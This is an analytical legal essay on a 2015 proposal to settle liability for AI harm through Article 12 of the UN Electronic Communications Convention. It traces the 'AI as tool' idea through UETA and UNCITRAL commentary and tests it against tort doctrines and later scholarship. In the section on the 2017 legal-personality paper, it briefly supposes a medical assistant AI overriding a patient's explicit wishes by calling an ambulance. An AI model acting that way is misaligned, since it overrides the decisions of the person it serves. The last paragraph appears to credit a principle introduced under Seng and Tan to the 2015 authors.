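# Čerka, Grigienė and Sirbikytė's proposal to settle liability for AI through the UN Electronic Communications Convention

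## The contract rule for automated messages, 1996 to 2005

In *Liability for damages caused by artificial intelligence* (2015), the Lithuanian lawyers Čerka, Grigienė and Sirbikytė asked who must pay when an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes damage. Because no law dealt with AI directly, they proposed applying Article 12 of a United Nations treaty on electronic contracts and treating the AI system as a tool whose results a person is responsible for.

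The treaty is the United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts of 2005 (the Convention). Its drafters were addressing a narrower problem than liability for AI. Companies had begun to let computers send and accept purchase orders, and lawyers had to work out whether an order bound anybody if no person had looked at it. Between 1996 and 2005, drafters at the United Nations and in the United States wrote several rules on this, in places borrowing one another's wording. Those rules mostly settle who an automated message is attributed to, and largely leave who pays for damage to other law.

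### Contract, tort and liability

Two branches of private law can require one person to compensate another. Contract law enforces agreements, so a mill that promises a bakery flour for Monday and delivers it on Friday may owe the bakery for the lost trade. Tort law, which lawyers in continental Europe usually call non-contractual liability, covers harm between people whether or not they have an agreement, as when a careless van driver knocks down a cyclist.

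Attribution means deciding whose act something legally is. When a purchasing clerk e-mails an order, the law treats the order as the company's. Liability is a legal duty to bear the consequences of an act, usually by paying compensation. If the company then refuses the goods, it may owe the seller damages. Attribution often comes first in such a dispute, but it does not decide the outcome. Even if the order is the company's, the company may owe nothing, for example because the seller lost no money or the contract was void for an unrelated reason.

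In tort, a claimant normally has to prove that the defendant was at fault. Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's wrong. If a van driver carelessly hits a cyclist while working, for example, the driver's employer has to compensate the cyclist even if the employer wasn't careless. Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove fault. In many legal systems, the keeper of a tiger is liable if it mauls someone, even if the cage was sound.

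### The 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce

The first of the texts was the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), a subsidiary body of the General Assembly that prepares trade-law texts for states. A model law is not binding by itself, but legislatures may copy it into national law, with or without changes. UNCITRAL (1999) published the text with a Guide to Enactment, which explains each article to legislators who might adopt it.

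Article 13 sets out when a message is attributed to its "originator", the person by whom or on whose behalf it appears to have been sent. The "addressee" is the person the originator means to reach. Under paragraph 2(b), a message counts as the originator's if it came from "an information system programmed by, or on behalf of, the originator to operate automatically". Suppose a wholesaler's stock program orders 500 boxes of screws overnight. The supplier, as addressee, may treat the order as the wholesaler's, and the wholesaler cannot object that a computer placed it.

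The rule applies "as between the originator and the addressee", so it has no bearing on a third person harmed by the transaction. It is this narrow because UNCITRAL took the article from an earlier model law on international credit transfers, where the concern was how to decide whose order a forged payment order was when an impostor had used the right code. UNCITRAL wrote in the Guide that the purpose of Article 13 "is not to assign responsibility". The article sets up a presumption about where a message came from. Early drafts included a paragraph leaving the legal consequences of an attributed message to national law, but the drafters later thought the point too obvious to need enacting and moved it to the Guide. The Guide does use the language of responsibility once, for unauthorised messages sent through the negligence of the originator or the addressee, but that responsibility is also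 between those two parties.

Under Article 13(5), the addressee may assume that the message it received is the one the originator meant to send, unless it knew or should have known that transmission had altered the contents. If an order for 500 boxes arrives as an order for 5,000, a supplier who should have noticed the error cannot hold the wholesaler to the larger quantity. On this wording, the exception does not help a wholesaler whose program composed a foolish order and transmitted it correctly. That wholesaler would have to rely on the national law of mistake.

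UNCITRAL warned in the Guide against reading the 1996 Model Law as making a computer "the subject of rights and obligations"; messages that a computer generates without human intervention originate from the legal entity on whose behalf it runs. The Model Law also covers commercial relationships "whether contractual or not", so its scope is wider than that of the treaty that followed.

### The tool comparison and the 2001 working group

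The comparison with a tool first appeared in this line of texts in the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), known as UETA. It was written by the US National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts statutes that states may adopt. The commissioners listed the 1996 Model Law among their sources. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or to respond to electronic records, without review by an individual. The commissioners gave two examples. In one, a customer orders a book through the website of Bookseller.com, whose machine takes and confirms the order. In the other, a carmaker's computer orders parts when its data fall within set parameters, and the supplier's computer confirms and processes the shipment.

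In official comment 5 to section 2, the commissioners described an electronic agent as a machine and a tool of the person who employs it. As a general rule, the employer of a tool is responsible for the results of using it, because "the tool has no independent volition of its own". However, they added that an electronic agent can, within its programming, initiate dealings and respond to other parties without further attention from its user once it has been switched on.

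The commissioners also wrote that UETA assumes an electronic agent can perform only within its preset programming, but that within the useful life of the Act there might be agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically". They quoted a 1996 article by the legal scholars Tom Allen and Robin Widdison, "Can Computers Make Contracts?", on computers that learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions. If such agents appeared, the commissioners wrote, courts may interpret the definition of an electronic agent to recognise the new capabilities. They did not indicate how this should affect the user's responsibility. A court could relax that responsibility because the tool had acquired something like volition, or keep it and merely extend the definition to cover more capable machines.

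The "results" in comment 5 are orders, confirmations and shipments, although the word alone could seem to cover physical injury. UETA applies to records and signatures relating to a transaction, meaning dealings between persons in business, commercial or governmental affairs. In the prefatory note, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws stressed that the Act leaves the substantive rules of contract unchanged.

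The idea reached the United Nations two years later, in 2001, when state delegations in UNCITRAL's working group on electronic commerce discussed a possible treaty on electronic contracting. The secretariat's note for the next session, *Electronic contracting* (2001), summarised the discussion and included a first draft of the treaty. The delegates accepted "electronic agent" as a convenient phrase but thought the analogy with a human sales agent inappropriate. Agency law, the law on people who act for others, includes principles that limit liability when the agent behaves faultily, and the delegates thought these could not be applied to a computer system. A company may sometimes escape a contract by proving that its salesman exceeded his authority, but under the working group's approach it could not use this defence for its software.

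The delegates replaced agency with a general principle that the person "on whose behalf a computer was programmed" should ultimately be responsible for any message the machine generates. The secretariat cited the working group's report for this principle and then added, almost word for word, UETA's sentence about the employer of a tool. Because it placed the citation before that sentence, the secretariat recorded the delegates as endorsing only the principle, and the comparison to a tool was its own gloss. UNCITRAL's later published commentary on Article 12 omits the comparison.

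### The Convention's scope

The working group drafted the Convention between March 2002 and October 2004, and the General Assembly adopted it on 23 November 2005. The published edition, UNCITRAL's *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts* (2007), contains the treaty and an explanatory note by the UNCITRAL secretariat. The note is commentary and is not part of the treaty.

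The Convention covers electronic messages that businesses based in different states use to make or carry out a contract (Article 1). Neither state has to have joined the Convention, as long as the law of a state that has joined governs the parties' dealings. Article 2 excludes contracts for personal, family or household purposes, along with certain financial transactions and negotiable documents such as bills of exchange. Article 3 lets the parties opt out of the Convention or change the effect of any of its provisions.

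The 2005 Convention never covers consumer purchases, such as a lawnmower for the buyer's own garden, even if the seller had no way of knowing that the buyer was a consumer. In that situation, a seller can still rely on the UN convention on the sale of goods. The 2005 drafters left out this exception because they thought the internet had made consumers far more likely to buy from sellers abroad. They also considered some of the new rules unsuitable for people who could not be expected to check their e-mail regularly.

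Within business dealings, the Convention covers messages between the parties to an existing or contemplated contract. UNCITRAL explained in the note that it does not cover a message between a party and an outsider, such as a notice to a public authority to obtain an export licence, merely because the message has some connection with the contract. The Convention also does not regulate the parties' rights and obligations under their contract, apart from a few rules that electronic communication seemed to require.

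The Convention was restricted to contracts partly because of a translation problem. Gabriel (2006), a former member of the United States delegation, recalled in *The United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts* that the Americans had proposed to cover all electronic "transactions", as UETA does. The drafters settled on "contract" because they could not find an acceptable broader term that worked in the other languages. This is some evidence that they did not deliberately reject a wider scope, but even the American proposal was about dealings between parties. When the drafters discussed penalties for a trader who failed to make contract terms available, they considered tort liability but judged it outside the scope of a uniform instrument on commercial law.

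### Article 12 and its commentary

The Convention's term for the trading program is "automated message system". Article 4(g) defines it as a computer program, or other automated means, used to initiate an action or to respond to messages or performances "without review or intervention by a natural person" each time. The definition depends on the absence of a person at the moment of action, not on how the program reaches its decisions, so a simple reordering script and a system that learns from market data can both satisfy it.

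Article 12, a single sentence, covers contracts formed between an automated message system and a person, or between two such systems. A court may not treat such a contract as invalid or unenforceable "on the sole ground" that nobody checked the system's individual actions or the contract they produced. The words "sole ground" mean that a contract can still fail for another reason under national law, such as fraud or a missing formality. The article does not name a responsible person or address damage. Gabriel thought it "really adds nothing new", since the law had accepted contracts made by machines at least since the invention of the vending machine.

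The secretariat's explanatory note is more detailed than Article 12 itself. In paragraph 210, the secretariat described the article as a non-discrimination rule, under which the lack of human review does not by itself prevent a contract from being formed. In paragraph 211, on attribution, it repeated the passage about learning machines that had appeared in UETA and in its own 2001 note. It wrote that practice at the time assumed a system that could perform only within its preset programming, although future systems might act autonomously, learn through experience and modify their own instructions. The American commissioners had told courts that they might adapt to such systems, but the secretariat drew no conclusion from the possibility.

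The 2015 proposal depends on a sentence in paragraph 212. The paragraph repeats the working group's rejection of the agency analogy and its general principle that the person on whose behalf a computer was programmed should ultimately be responsible for any message the machine generates. The secretariat dated these views to the preparation of the 1996 Model Law but cited the working group's 2001 report for them. The sentence is commentary, which may guide a court in reading a treaty but does not itself create a duty.

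In paragraph 213 the secretariat called Article 12 an "enabling provision" and repeated the warning from 1996 against reading it as giving a computer rights or obligations. Automatic messages originate from the legal entity on whose behalf the system "is operated", and rules outside the Convention govern any questions of agency. The previous paragraph had instead placed responsibility on the person for whom the computer was "programmed". Both descriptions fit a company that writes its own ordering software, but they may not fit the same person when a company rents a finished system from a developer, and the commentary on Article 12 offers no way to choose between them.

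Gabriel's account differs from the official one on agency. He wrote that computers can contract "only as agents of the person for whom they are operating", and he presented Article 12 as an application of the ordinary rule that an agent can form a contract. He and the secretariat agree on the practical result, since both hold the person behind the machine responsible for its messages. He also noted that the 1996 Model Law and UETA contain provisions on attribution, whereas the Convention "does not have a specific attribution rule". The closest provision is Article 4(d), which defines an originator as a party by whom, or on whose behalf, a communication has been sent or generated. Article 5(2) allows courts to fill gaps from the Convention's general principles, but only for "matters governed by this Convention". If those principles don't settle the question, the court must turn to the applicable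 national law.

### Messages that nobody could have anticipated

Article 14, the Convention's one rule on errors, protects people who make an input error while dealing with another party's automated system. If the system gives them no opportunity to correct the error, they may withdraw the part of the message that contains it. The person, or the business for which the person was acting, must give notice as soon as possible and must not have taken any material benefit from the transaction. The article does not cover errors made by the automated system.

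In 2001 the working group had discussed errors made by automated systems. It started from the principle that such errors should ultimately be attributable to the person on whose behalf the system operated. According to the secretariat's note, the delegates also recognised that some circumstances might justify relaxing this principle, for instance where a system produced erroneous messages in a way that the person could not reasonably have anticipated. They suggested considering how much control the person had over the software and whether the system gave the other party a chance to correct errors. The secretariat searched national and regional legislation on electronic commerce for a provision on errors by the system itself, found none, and left the subject out of its draft.

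UNCITRAL left this out of the Convention. In paragraph 230 of the explanatory note, it restated both the principle and the possible mitigation. It added that the extent of a party's responsibility for "all its actions" (the system's) may depend on factors such as control over the programming. National laws might give different answers on different facts. UNCITRAL therefore thought it too early for uniform rules and preferred to let the case law develop.

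The principle in paragraph 212 is therefore less firm than it looks when quoted alone, and it is weakest for the kind of system that paragraph 211 describes. For example, a purchasing program that learns from price data might order forty years' supply of gaskets from a foreign manufacturer. Under Article 12, the buyer cannot argue that the contract is invalid merely because no employee saw the order. The national law governing the contract determines whether the buyer can escape the contract by arguing that it had no reason to expect such an order and no control over how the program learned.

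## The 2015 article and its argument

Paulius Čerka and Jurgita Grigienė taught private law at Vytautas Magnus University in Kaunas, Lithuania, and practised at the law firm Čerka ir partneriai, where Gintarė Sirbikytė was also an attorney. Their article came out online on 22 April 2015 and then in *Computer Law and Security Review* (volume 31, issue 3, pages 376 to 389).

### The steps of the argument

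Čerka and colleagues reasoned as follows:

1. AI systems differ from conventional algorithms because they train themselves and store their own experience. An AI system may therefore act differently in the same situation, depending on what it did before.
2. A system that learns, acts independently and makes its own decisions in pursuit of goals can cause damage. Someone will then claim compensation, and existing law has to provide the answer.
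3. Neither national nor international law recognises AI as a subject of law, meaning a holder of rights and duties. The AI system therefore cannot be liable itself.
4. No law regulates AI directly.
5. In the absence of such a law, Article 12 of the Convention can be applied. The authors took it to make the person on whose behalf a computer was programmed responsible for the computer's messages.
6. This interpretation agrees with a general rule that the principal of a tool is responsible for the results of using it, since a tool has no will of its own.
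7. For the purposes of liability, AI is thus a tool (the authors' term is "AI-as-Tool"), and in some cases vicarious and strict liability apply to its actions.

An example shows the difficulty in the first two steps. Suppose two identical robots carry boxes in a warehouse. One has worked there for a year and has learned that a certain aisle is nearly always empty, so it speeds up there. The other arrived yesterday and keeps to a walking pace. A worker steps into the aisle and the experienced robot breaks his ankle. Neither the manufacturer nor the warehouse company chose that speed, and the worker may struggle to prove that either was careless.

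The worker cannot sue the robot either. The third step still describes the law for today's AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains that in most jurisdictions only a recognised legal person can owe duties, be sued or pay damages, and that AI agents have no legal personality.

In the fifth step, Čerka, Grigienė and Sirbikytė use a treaty on contracts to identify somebody who can pay. The seventh step is more limited than it may look because it covers only "some cases", which the abstract does not specify. It also combines two forms of liability that work differently.

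### The wording of the two key sentences

Čerka and colleagues wrote in their abstract that Article 12 "states" that the person behind the computer should ultimately be responsible for its messages. Article 12 contains no such statement. The sentence comes from paragraph 212 of the explanatory note by UNCITRAL's secretariat, which uses nearly the same words.

Because the note is only commentary, a company facing a claim could object that nobody enacted the duty it allegedly breached. The note's verb is also a weak basis for a claim. Drafters use "should ultimately be responsible" to describe a principle that guides their work, while a binding provision would normally use "shall" or "is".

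More generously, "states" can be read as a loose word for "implies". The authors called their view an "interpretation", and one can argue that Article 12 presupposes the principle in paragraph 212. A valid contract needs parties, and a computer cannot be one. If a court must not reject a contract merely because a machine concluded it, somebody has to be bound by it, and the obvious candidate is the person for whom the machine was operating. But this implication only covers who is party to the contract, and the worker with the broken ankle is not party to any contract that the robot concluded.

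The sentence about tools in the sixth step closely follows the American commissioners' official comment to UETA. The main change is that Čerka and colleagues wrote of the "principal" of a tool, where the commissioners wrote of its "employer", meaning its user. In agency law, a principal is the person for whom an agent acts, so the word suggests a relationship between two actors rather than a person using a tool. The change may be no more than a paraphrase, but it brings back the vocabulary of agency that the UN working group had decided against in 2001, and it makes the later move to vicarious liability look more natural than it would after "user".

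Čerka, Grigienė and Sirbikytė presented the tool rule as support for their reading of Article 12. The UN secretariat had already paired the two ideas in its 2001 note, so they did not have separate origins, and the agreement between them is only weak evidence that a general rule exists outside the law of electronic contracts.

### Independent decisions and a tool without volition

Čerka and colleagues began with systems that make individual decisions but ended with a rule whose stated reason is that a tool has no independent volition. They thus applied the rule to the machines for which the American commissioners and the UN secretariat had left the question of responsibility open.

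One reply is that learning differs from volition. The warehouse robot learned to speed up in an empty aisle, but it did so to deliver boxes, a goal people had given it. The authors themselves described AI as operating through the pursuit of goals. A company that sets the goal and leaves the choice of means to a machine has taken a risk for its own benefit, so it seems fair that it should bear the loss when the machine chooses badly. This reasoning works well for the robot, but less well if the system forms intermediate goals that nobody gave it, or if different companies set the goal and shaped the learning.

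According to Osmani (2020), in *The Complexity of Criminal Liability of AI Systems*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow objected to holding programmers liable for autonomous machines, comparing it to holding parents responsible for children who have left their care. The comparison has some force for a developer that sold a system years ago and has had no contact with it since, but much less for a warehouse company that runs the robot every day and can switch it off.

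A better reply is to concede the point about volition and defend the conclusion on other grounds. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, also regards AI systems as instruments that people create and use for their own benefit. Lior would make the person behind the system pay for a practical reason, which is that a bystander usually cannot protect herself against a harmful AI system, while the person in control can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the system. Liability gives that person a reason to do these things. This argument holds even if the machine does not follow a preset program, although precautions and insurance are harder to arrange when nobody can predict what the machine will do.

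If Lior is right, Čerka, Grigienė and Sirbikytė's conclusion can still hold without the reason they gave for it. Lior also argues that choosing a legal analogy is a policy decision, because similarity alone is not enough to determine which comparison is best. A learning robot is like a tool in that it has no legal rights, but it is also like an employee in that it exercises some discretion. A court that chooses either comparison must still explain why the shared feature should determine who pays.

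More recently, Yao (2026) has proposed treating the tool as only one of several cases. Yao's concern is with agentic systems, where the path to the harm may be one that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee. The proposal draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning and on the common law about people who act together, and it sorts cases by how the person and the system interacted:

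- In "pure tool use", the ordinary rules on defective products and inadequate warnings apply.
- In "collaborative planning", Yao turns to the law on independent contractors, professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation.
- In "autonomous drift", Yao relies on strict product liability and on the rules about employees who stray from their work.

The warehouse robot could plausibly count as a case of drift, because it caused the injury through a habit nobody had chosen. If so, the systems in the first step of the 2015 argument would often not count as tools under Yao's scheme. Under the rules for straying employees, an employer generally remains liable when a driver makes a small detour, but not when the driver abandons the job for his own business, which lawyers call a "frolic". The UN working group had wanted to rule out this kind of defence for software.

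### Vicarious liability without a wrongdoer

The seventh step raises a separate problem. Under the American restatement of agency law, which Lior cites on vicarious liability, an employer is liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment. If a van driver was driving carefully and a cyclist swerved into the van, the driver committed no tort and the employer owes nothing.

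A tool cannot commit a tort. If a ladder collapses, its owner may be liable for neglecting repairs, strictly liable under a special rule, or not liable at all, but the owner is never liable for a wrong committed by the ladder. Calling AI a tool is therefore consistent with strict liability and with liability for the user's own fault, but it seems to rule out the vicarious liability that Čerka, Grigienė and Sirbikytė derived from it.

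Osmani, writing mainly about criminal law, also combines these two ideas. Osmani discusses the tool view under the heading of strict liability, then explains it through the employer's vicarious liability for employees, and ends by describing the tools as "agents acting on behalf of several individuals", including the producer, the programmer, the seller and the user. This confusion creates a practical problem because an employee usually has one identifiable employer, whereas an AI system may have half a dozen candidates for the role, and the tool comparison does not help a court choose between them.

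Criminal law has a tidier way of treating a machine as an instrument. Osmani describes the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy's model of "perpetration by another", in which a programmer who designs a robot to commit an offence, or a person who uses it to commit one, is the perpetrator and the robot is an innocent agent. The model requires criminal intent by a person, so it would not cover an accident like the one in the warehouse.

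Lior again offers the best defence of the seventh step, seeing no conflict between calling AI an instrument and calling it an agent. Lior describes AI systems as "judgment-proof agents". A person is judgment-proof if they cannot pay a court award against them. When an employee is judgment-proof, the injured person recovers from the employer, and Lior argues that the same should happen with AI, under the doctrine of *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"). Calling the machine an agent in this sense gives it no rights or duties. To illustrate the relationship, Lior adapts the legal scholar Jack Balkin's example of the golem of Jewish legend, in which the rabbi is the principal and pays for the damage the creature does.

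This explains why a human should pay, but a court still has to decide when. It could ask whether the robot drove less carefully than it should have, as it would ask about a van driver. That would closely parallel vicarious liability and require a standard of care for machines. Alternatively, the court could hold the company strictly liable for any injury the robot causes, however carefully it drove. The worker would then have to prove only that the robot broke his ankle.

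Lior openly argues for strict liability and justifies it by the comparison with employers. Čerka and colleagues could do the same. Their "vicarious and strict liability" would then be a single rule of strict liability, and the comparison with employment would mainly serve to identify who pays.

### The 2017 paper on legal personality

In *Is it possible to grant legal personality to artificial intelligence software systems?* (2017), Čerka, Grigienė and Sirbikytė returned to the third step of their 2015 argument and asked whether the law could recognise AI systems as legal subjects after all. They again began with systems that learn from experience, which they said operate "autonomously rather than automatically". The American commissioners had used almost the same contrast in 1999 to distinguish machines that did not yet exist. The 2017 paper applied it to existing technology, including Google's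 self-driving cars, which had been in 11 accidents over 1.7 million miles, and digital assistants such as Siri.

Čerka, Grigienė and Sirbikytė concluded that technologies based on machine learning, expert systems or neural networks "can no longer be treated as objects". This is hard to reconcile with the idea of AI as a tool, since a tool is an object. It is also too broad, because expert systems typically apply rules that people have written for them and so lack the capacity to learn on which the authors based their case.

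Čerka, Grigienė and Sirbikytė compared AI with natural persons and with companies to find a suitable legal status for it. Osmani reports that they favoured making AI an artificial subject of law, similar to a corporation, because AI systems already deal with other legal subjects and everyone's rights and obligations would be clearer if the law recognised this. Čerka and colleagues also considered cases where a system acts in a person's best interests but against that person's wishes, as a medical assistant might by calling an ambulance for a patient who had told it not to. It is awkward to describe the system in such a case as simply the patient's instrument.

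The European Parliament raised a similar idea in a resolution of February 2017, which suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might be given the status of "electronic person" and made responsible for damage they caused. Osmani reports that the law lecturer Nathalie Nevejans objected in a 2018 open letter to the European Commission, arguing that legal status for robots would conflict with human rights. Lior objects that an AI system, unlike a company, has no assets to pay damages with unless someone provides them, and that liability can induce only a human in control to take care.

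In their 2017 paper, Čerka, Grigienė and Sirbikytė changed their view of what AI is but kept much of their earlier answer. In 2015 they had asked what courts could do under existing law, and in 2017 they accepted that no legal system yet recognised AI as a subject of law. Until a legislature acts, the injured worker still needs a human or a company to sue. This might remain true even after the reform they had in mind, because they concluded that AI should have only the rights and obligations that legislators strictly define. A legislature could, for example, let an AI system conclude contracts in its own name while leaving the company that runs it liable for injuries.

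## Whether a contract rule can decide who pays for accidental harm

Suppose a furniture maker in Lithuania uses an AI system to buy metal fittings from a supplier in Singapore, and the two companies have agreed that Singapore law governs their contract. The system orders 10,000 fittings instead of 100. At €20 each, the company faces a bill of €200,000 instead of €2,000. Separately, an AI-driven robot in the company's warehouse swerves into a walkway and breaks a visitor's leg.

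Čerka and colleagues would apply the same principle to both events, that the person behind the machine is responsible for what it does. But the Convention resolves only part of the dispute over the order, and it does not resolve any of the visitor's claim.

### The mistaken order

Under Article 12, the furniture maker cannot escape the purchase merely because no employee reviewed it. UNCITRAL explained in the note that only one of the systems involved has to be able to complete its task without a person, so the rule would still apply if a clerk at the supplier had confirmed the sale by hand.

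The error rule in Article 14 does not help the company either, because its own software set the number. The company has to rely on the national law of mistake.

In some legal systems, a party that wants to get out of a contract because of a mistake has to show that the other side knew or ought to have known of it. UNCITRAL thought this almost impossible to prove when the other side is an automated process. A salesperson who sold a company 100 fittings every month might query an order for 10,000, but a program might simply ship them.

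If the contract stands, the furniture maker owes €200,000 and receives the fittings. If it refuses them, sales law determines the supplier's damages. The developer of the purchasing software is not a party to the sale, although the furniture maker may be able to recover part of its loss under the software licence.

### Three gaps in the visitor's case

Article 12 protects the validity of contracts but gives nobody a right to compensation. Even the supplier must rely on some other rule to get its money. The visitor has no contract to defend and wants payment for medical bills and lost wages.

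The Convention also covers only dealings between parties to an actual or contemplated contract. It would not cover the injury even if the visitor were the supplier's sales manager, who had flown in to sort out the order. The supplier is the party to the contract, not its manager, and the broken leg has nothing to do with forming or performing the sale.

Finally, the Convention is about messages. Article 4(a) defines a communication as a "statement, declaration, demand, notice or request" that the parties make in connection with a contract, and a robot's swerve is none of these. Article 12 applies only where an automated message system's interaction with a person or another system forms a contract. A collision therefore falls outside it, even though a defender of the proposal could argue that a swerve is an "action" that such a system may "initiate" under Article 4(g).

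### The states that have joined

Only six countries had joined the Convention when the 2015 article appeared, according to the dates in UNCITRAL's status list: Singapore, Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Russia, Congo and Montenegro. Eighteen had joined by the time UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Thailand became the nineteenth in 2025, according to the UN Information Service (2025), and El Salvador and Iran joined later that year.

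In June 2026, 21 states were party to the UN Electronic Communications Convention. Neither Lithuania nor any other EU state was among them. China and South Korea had signed but not ratified it, and Russia applies it only if the parties to a contract have agreed to it.

A Lithuanian court might still have to apply the Convention to the order for fittings, because Singapore has joined and its law governs the contract. The court would have no similar reason to apply it in the visitor's case. A Lithuanian judge who relied on paragraph 212 of the explanatory note to decide that case would be using commentary on a treaty that Lithuania has not joined and that does not cover such cases.

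### The defence by analogy

The strongest defence of Čerka, Grigienė and Sirbikytė's proposal is that it borrows from Article 12 only a principle about who is responsible for what a machine does. If that principle is sound, a court could extend it to accidents by analogy, even if Article 12 itself does not cover them.

Under Article 5(2), courts fill gaps in the Convention by applying its general principles, but only for matters that the Convention governs. Compensation for a broken leg is not such a matter, so a court would not apply those principles to it.

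Even if it did, it might not find the one it needed. On its page about the Convention, UNCITRAL lists three fundamental principles of electronic commerce legislation that the treaty incorporates:

- non-discrimination, meaning that a message is not invalid just because it is electronic;
- technological neutrality, meaning that the law does not favour one technology over another;
- functional equivalence, meaning that an electronic record can satisfy a legal requirement if it does the job of the paper one.

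Responsibility for a machine's output is not on the list.

A judge could also set Article 5(2) aside and reason by analogy under national law, and there is a reasonable argument for doing so. The supplier chose to deal with the furniture maker and could have protected itself, for example by requiring a manager's signature on large orders. If the company is still responsible to the supplier for what its machine does, it should surely be responsible to a visitor, who had no chance to take such precautions.

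The two burdens in this argument are different. A buyer that has to honour a mistaken order gets goods in return, and the price limits what it can owe. A company that faces an injury claim gets nothing, and the amount at stake depends on how badly the robot hurt somebody. A legislature might reasonably impose the first burden without a finding of fault but hesitate to impose the second. The analogy gives a judge a reason to look first at the company, but the judge would still need another reason to make it pay when nobody was careless.

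### Ways for the visitor to claim

The visitor would have to sue under national tort law. A negligence claim would require proof that somebody at the company or one of its suppliers was careless. Soyer and Tettenborn (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and civil liability*, explain that liability for ordinary machines in English law depends on whether the people handling or controlling them were at fault. A company that took reasonable care to use an apparently sound machine is not liable.

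This works for a forklift with worn brakes, which a mechanic should have noticed. It works less well for AI. Developers design many AI systems to run without supervision, and people cannot readily understand how they work, so there may be nobody who should have noticed a problem.

The problem may extend beyond negligence. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that product liability and strict liability claims also depend on foreseeability, and that companies developing AI often say they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision.

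Vicarious liability would help the visitor if an employee was at fault. For example, if a supervisor had watched the robot cut across the walkway all week and left it running, the company would pay for the supervisor's carelessness. If no employee was careless, the visitor could not recover anything under the ordinary doctrine.

A strict liability claim needs a rule in national law that covers warehouse robots. When Soyer and Tettenborn wrote, England and Wales had a special liability rule for automated vehicles but none for other AI. The visitor might try an older strict liability rule, such as the one in *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case of 1868 about dangerous things that escape from land, but that rule seems a poor fit for a robot that never left the warehouse.

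A product liability claim is mainly against the manufacturer, and the visitor has to show that the robot was defective. Soyer and Tettenborn thought that AI on its own was almost certainly not a "product" under the EU's 1985 directive, because it is intangible, but that AI built into a physical object during production might be. (The EU has since adopted a replacement for that directive.) The visitor therefore has a better chance with a robot than with a purely online system.

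The meaning of "defect" is less clear for a machine that learns. American courts generally apply strict liability to manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its intended design, and a test closer to negligence to defects in the design itself. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, accepts that this distinction does not fit AI neatly and proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. That would help the visitor more if the robot learned to swerve at the factory, from poor data, than if it learned to do so in the furniture maker's own aisles.

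### Identifying the person behind the robot

The furniture maker would be a less obvious defendant if more companies were involved. Suppose that one company trained the navigation software, another built the robot, the furniture maker bought it, and a logistics contractor was running the warehouse at 11 p.m., when the visitor was hurt.

Both of the explanatory note's wordings leave it unclear which company should pay. The company for whom the computer "was programmed" could be the manufacturer, which commissioned the software, or the furniture maker, if someone adapted the software to its warehouse. The company for whom it "is operated" could be the furniture maker or the contractor, which earns its fee by operating the robot. Asking who benefits from the robot doesn't narrow the choice, because all four companies do.

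This ambiguity matters much less in contract law, because the message itself usually identifies the person "on whose behalf" it was sent. An order for fittings, for example, normally names a buyer, so the supplier knows whom to invoice. A collision involves no such message, so a court would need a separate rule to choose among the candidates.

A Brazilian paper offers some evidence of whom Čerka, Grigienė and Sirbikytė would have held liable. *Responsabilidade Civil dos Atos Autônomos da Inteligência Artificial* ("Civil liability for the autonomous acts of artificial intelligence"), by Canale and Gabriela Samrsla Moller (2022), was submitted to a committee of jurists advising Brazil's Senate. In its account of the 2015 article, the owner of an AI is liable for what the AI does, as a master once was for slaves, a parent is for a child and an employer is for an employee.

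Canale also reports that Čerka, Grigienė and Sirbikytė criticised the comparison with a person who keeps a thing or an animal. This is surprising because their theory classes AI as a tool. Of their three comparisons, only slavery involved an actor whom the law treated as property.

Choosing the owner makes the rule clearer, but the owner may not control the robot. If the furniture maker leased the robot, the owner might be a finance company that has never seen it. That company could do little to prevent the accident, which weakens the practical case for making it pay.

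According to Canale, the 2015 article was more protective of programmers because liability would burden them disproportionately and encourage them to work in parallel markets. Canale describes this protection in one passage as a rule that programmers cannot be liable, and in another as a rule that they are liable only for proven fault. The second version is easier to defend, since a programmer who ignored a known defect in the robot's collision sensor should not escape liability because other programmers were careful.

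### The tool label in Brazilian scholarship

Canale explains the tool theory without using Article 12. The theory is one of four categories in the paper, and the AI's function determines which one applies. If a company uses AI as a tool, the person who is supposed to supervise it is strictly liable. The other categories are AI as a product, AI as part of a risky business activity, and AI as a producer of creative work.

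Canale would apply the risk category when an AI's unpredictability causes harm despite proper supervision. This category could cover much of the harm caused by the learning systems that interested Čerka, Grigienė and Sirbikytė.

An earlier Brazilian article, *A responsabilidade civil pelos atos autônomos da inteligência artificial* (2017), also cites the 2015 article. It compares the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics with three theories from foreign scholarship: AI as a tool, with liability for its user or owner; product liability; and strict liability for the management of risk. It concludes that the resolution treats the three as complementary but leans towards strict liability for whoever is best placed to reduce the risk, backed by compulsory insurance. Depending on the risk, that might be the robot's manufacturer in one case and its user in another.

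Calling AI a tool does not even settle whether liability should be strict. Divino (2024), in *Inteligência artificial, danos e responsabilidade*, agrees that AI is a tool with no rights or duties, but concludes from this only that someone else must be liable. Brazilian law imposes strict liability only where a statute provides for it or the activity is risky by nature. Divino argues that lawyers should not presume AI is risky by nature without data on the harm it causes, and therefore favours fault-based liability.

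Canale and Divino both regard the robot as a tool, but only Canale's approach would let the visitor win without proving that anyone was careless.

### The machine's act as the company's act

Seng and Tan's *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (2021) probably has the best developed version of the tool idea. They reject the view that software can be a legal agent, arguing that American agency law requires an agent to be a person. Supporters of that view suggest that software could bind its user to a contract just as a child can bind a parent without having full legal capacity. Seng and Tan reply that the child must at least understand the task and consent to it.

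Čerka, Grigienė and Sirbikytė propose an "instrumentality principle", under which the law would treat an electronic agent as an instrument or extension of its human principal's acts, in tort as well as contract. If a furniture maker's electronic agent orders fittings or drives into a visitor, the law would treat the act as the furniture maker's own.

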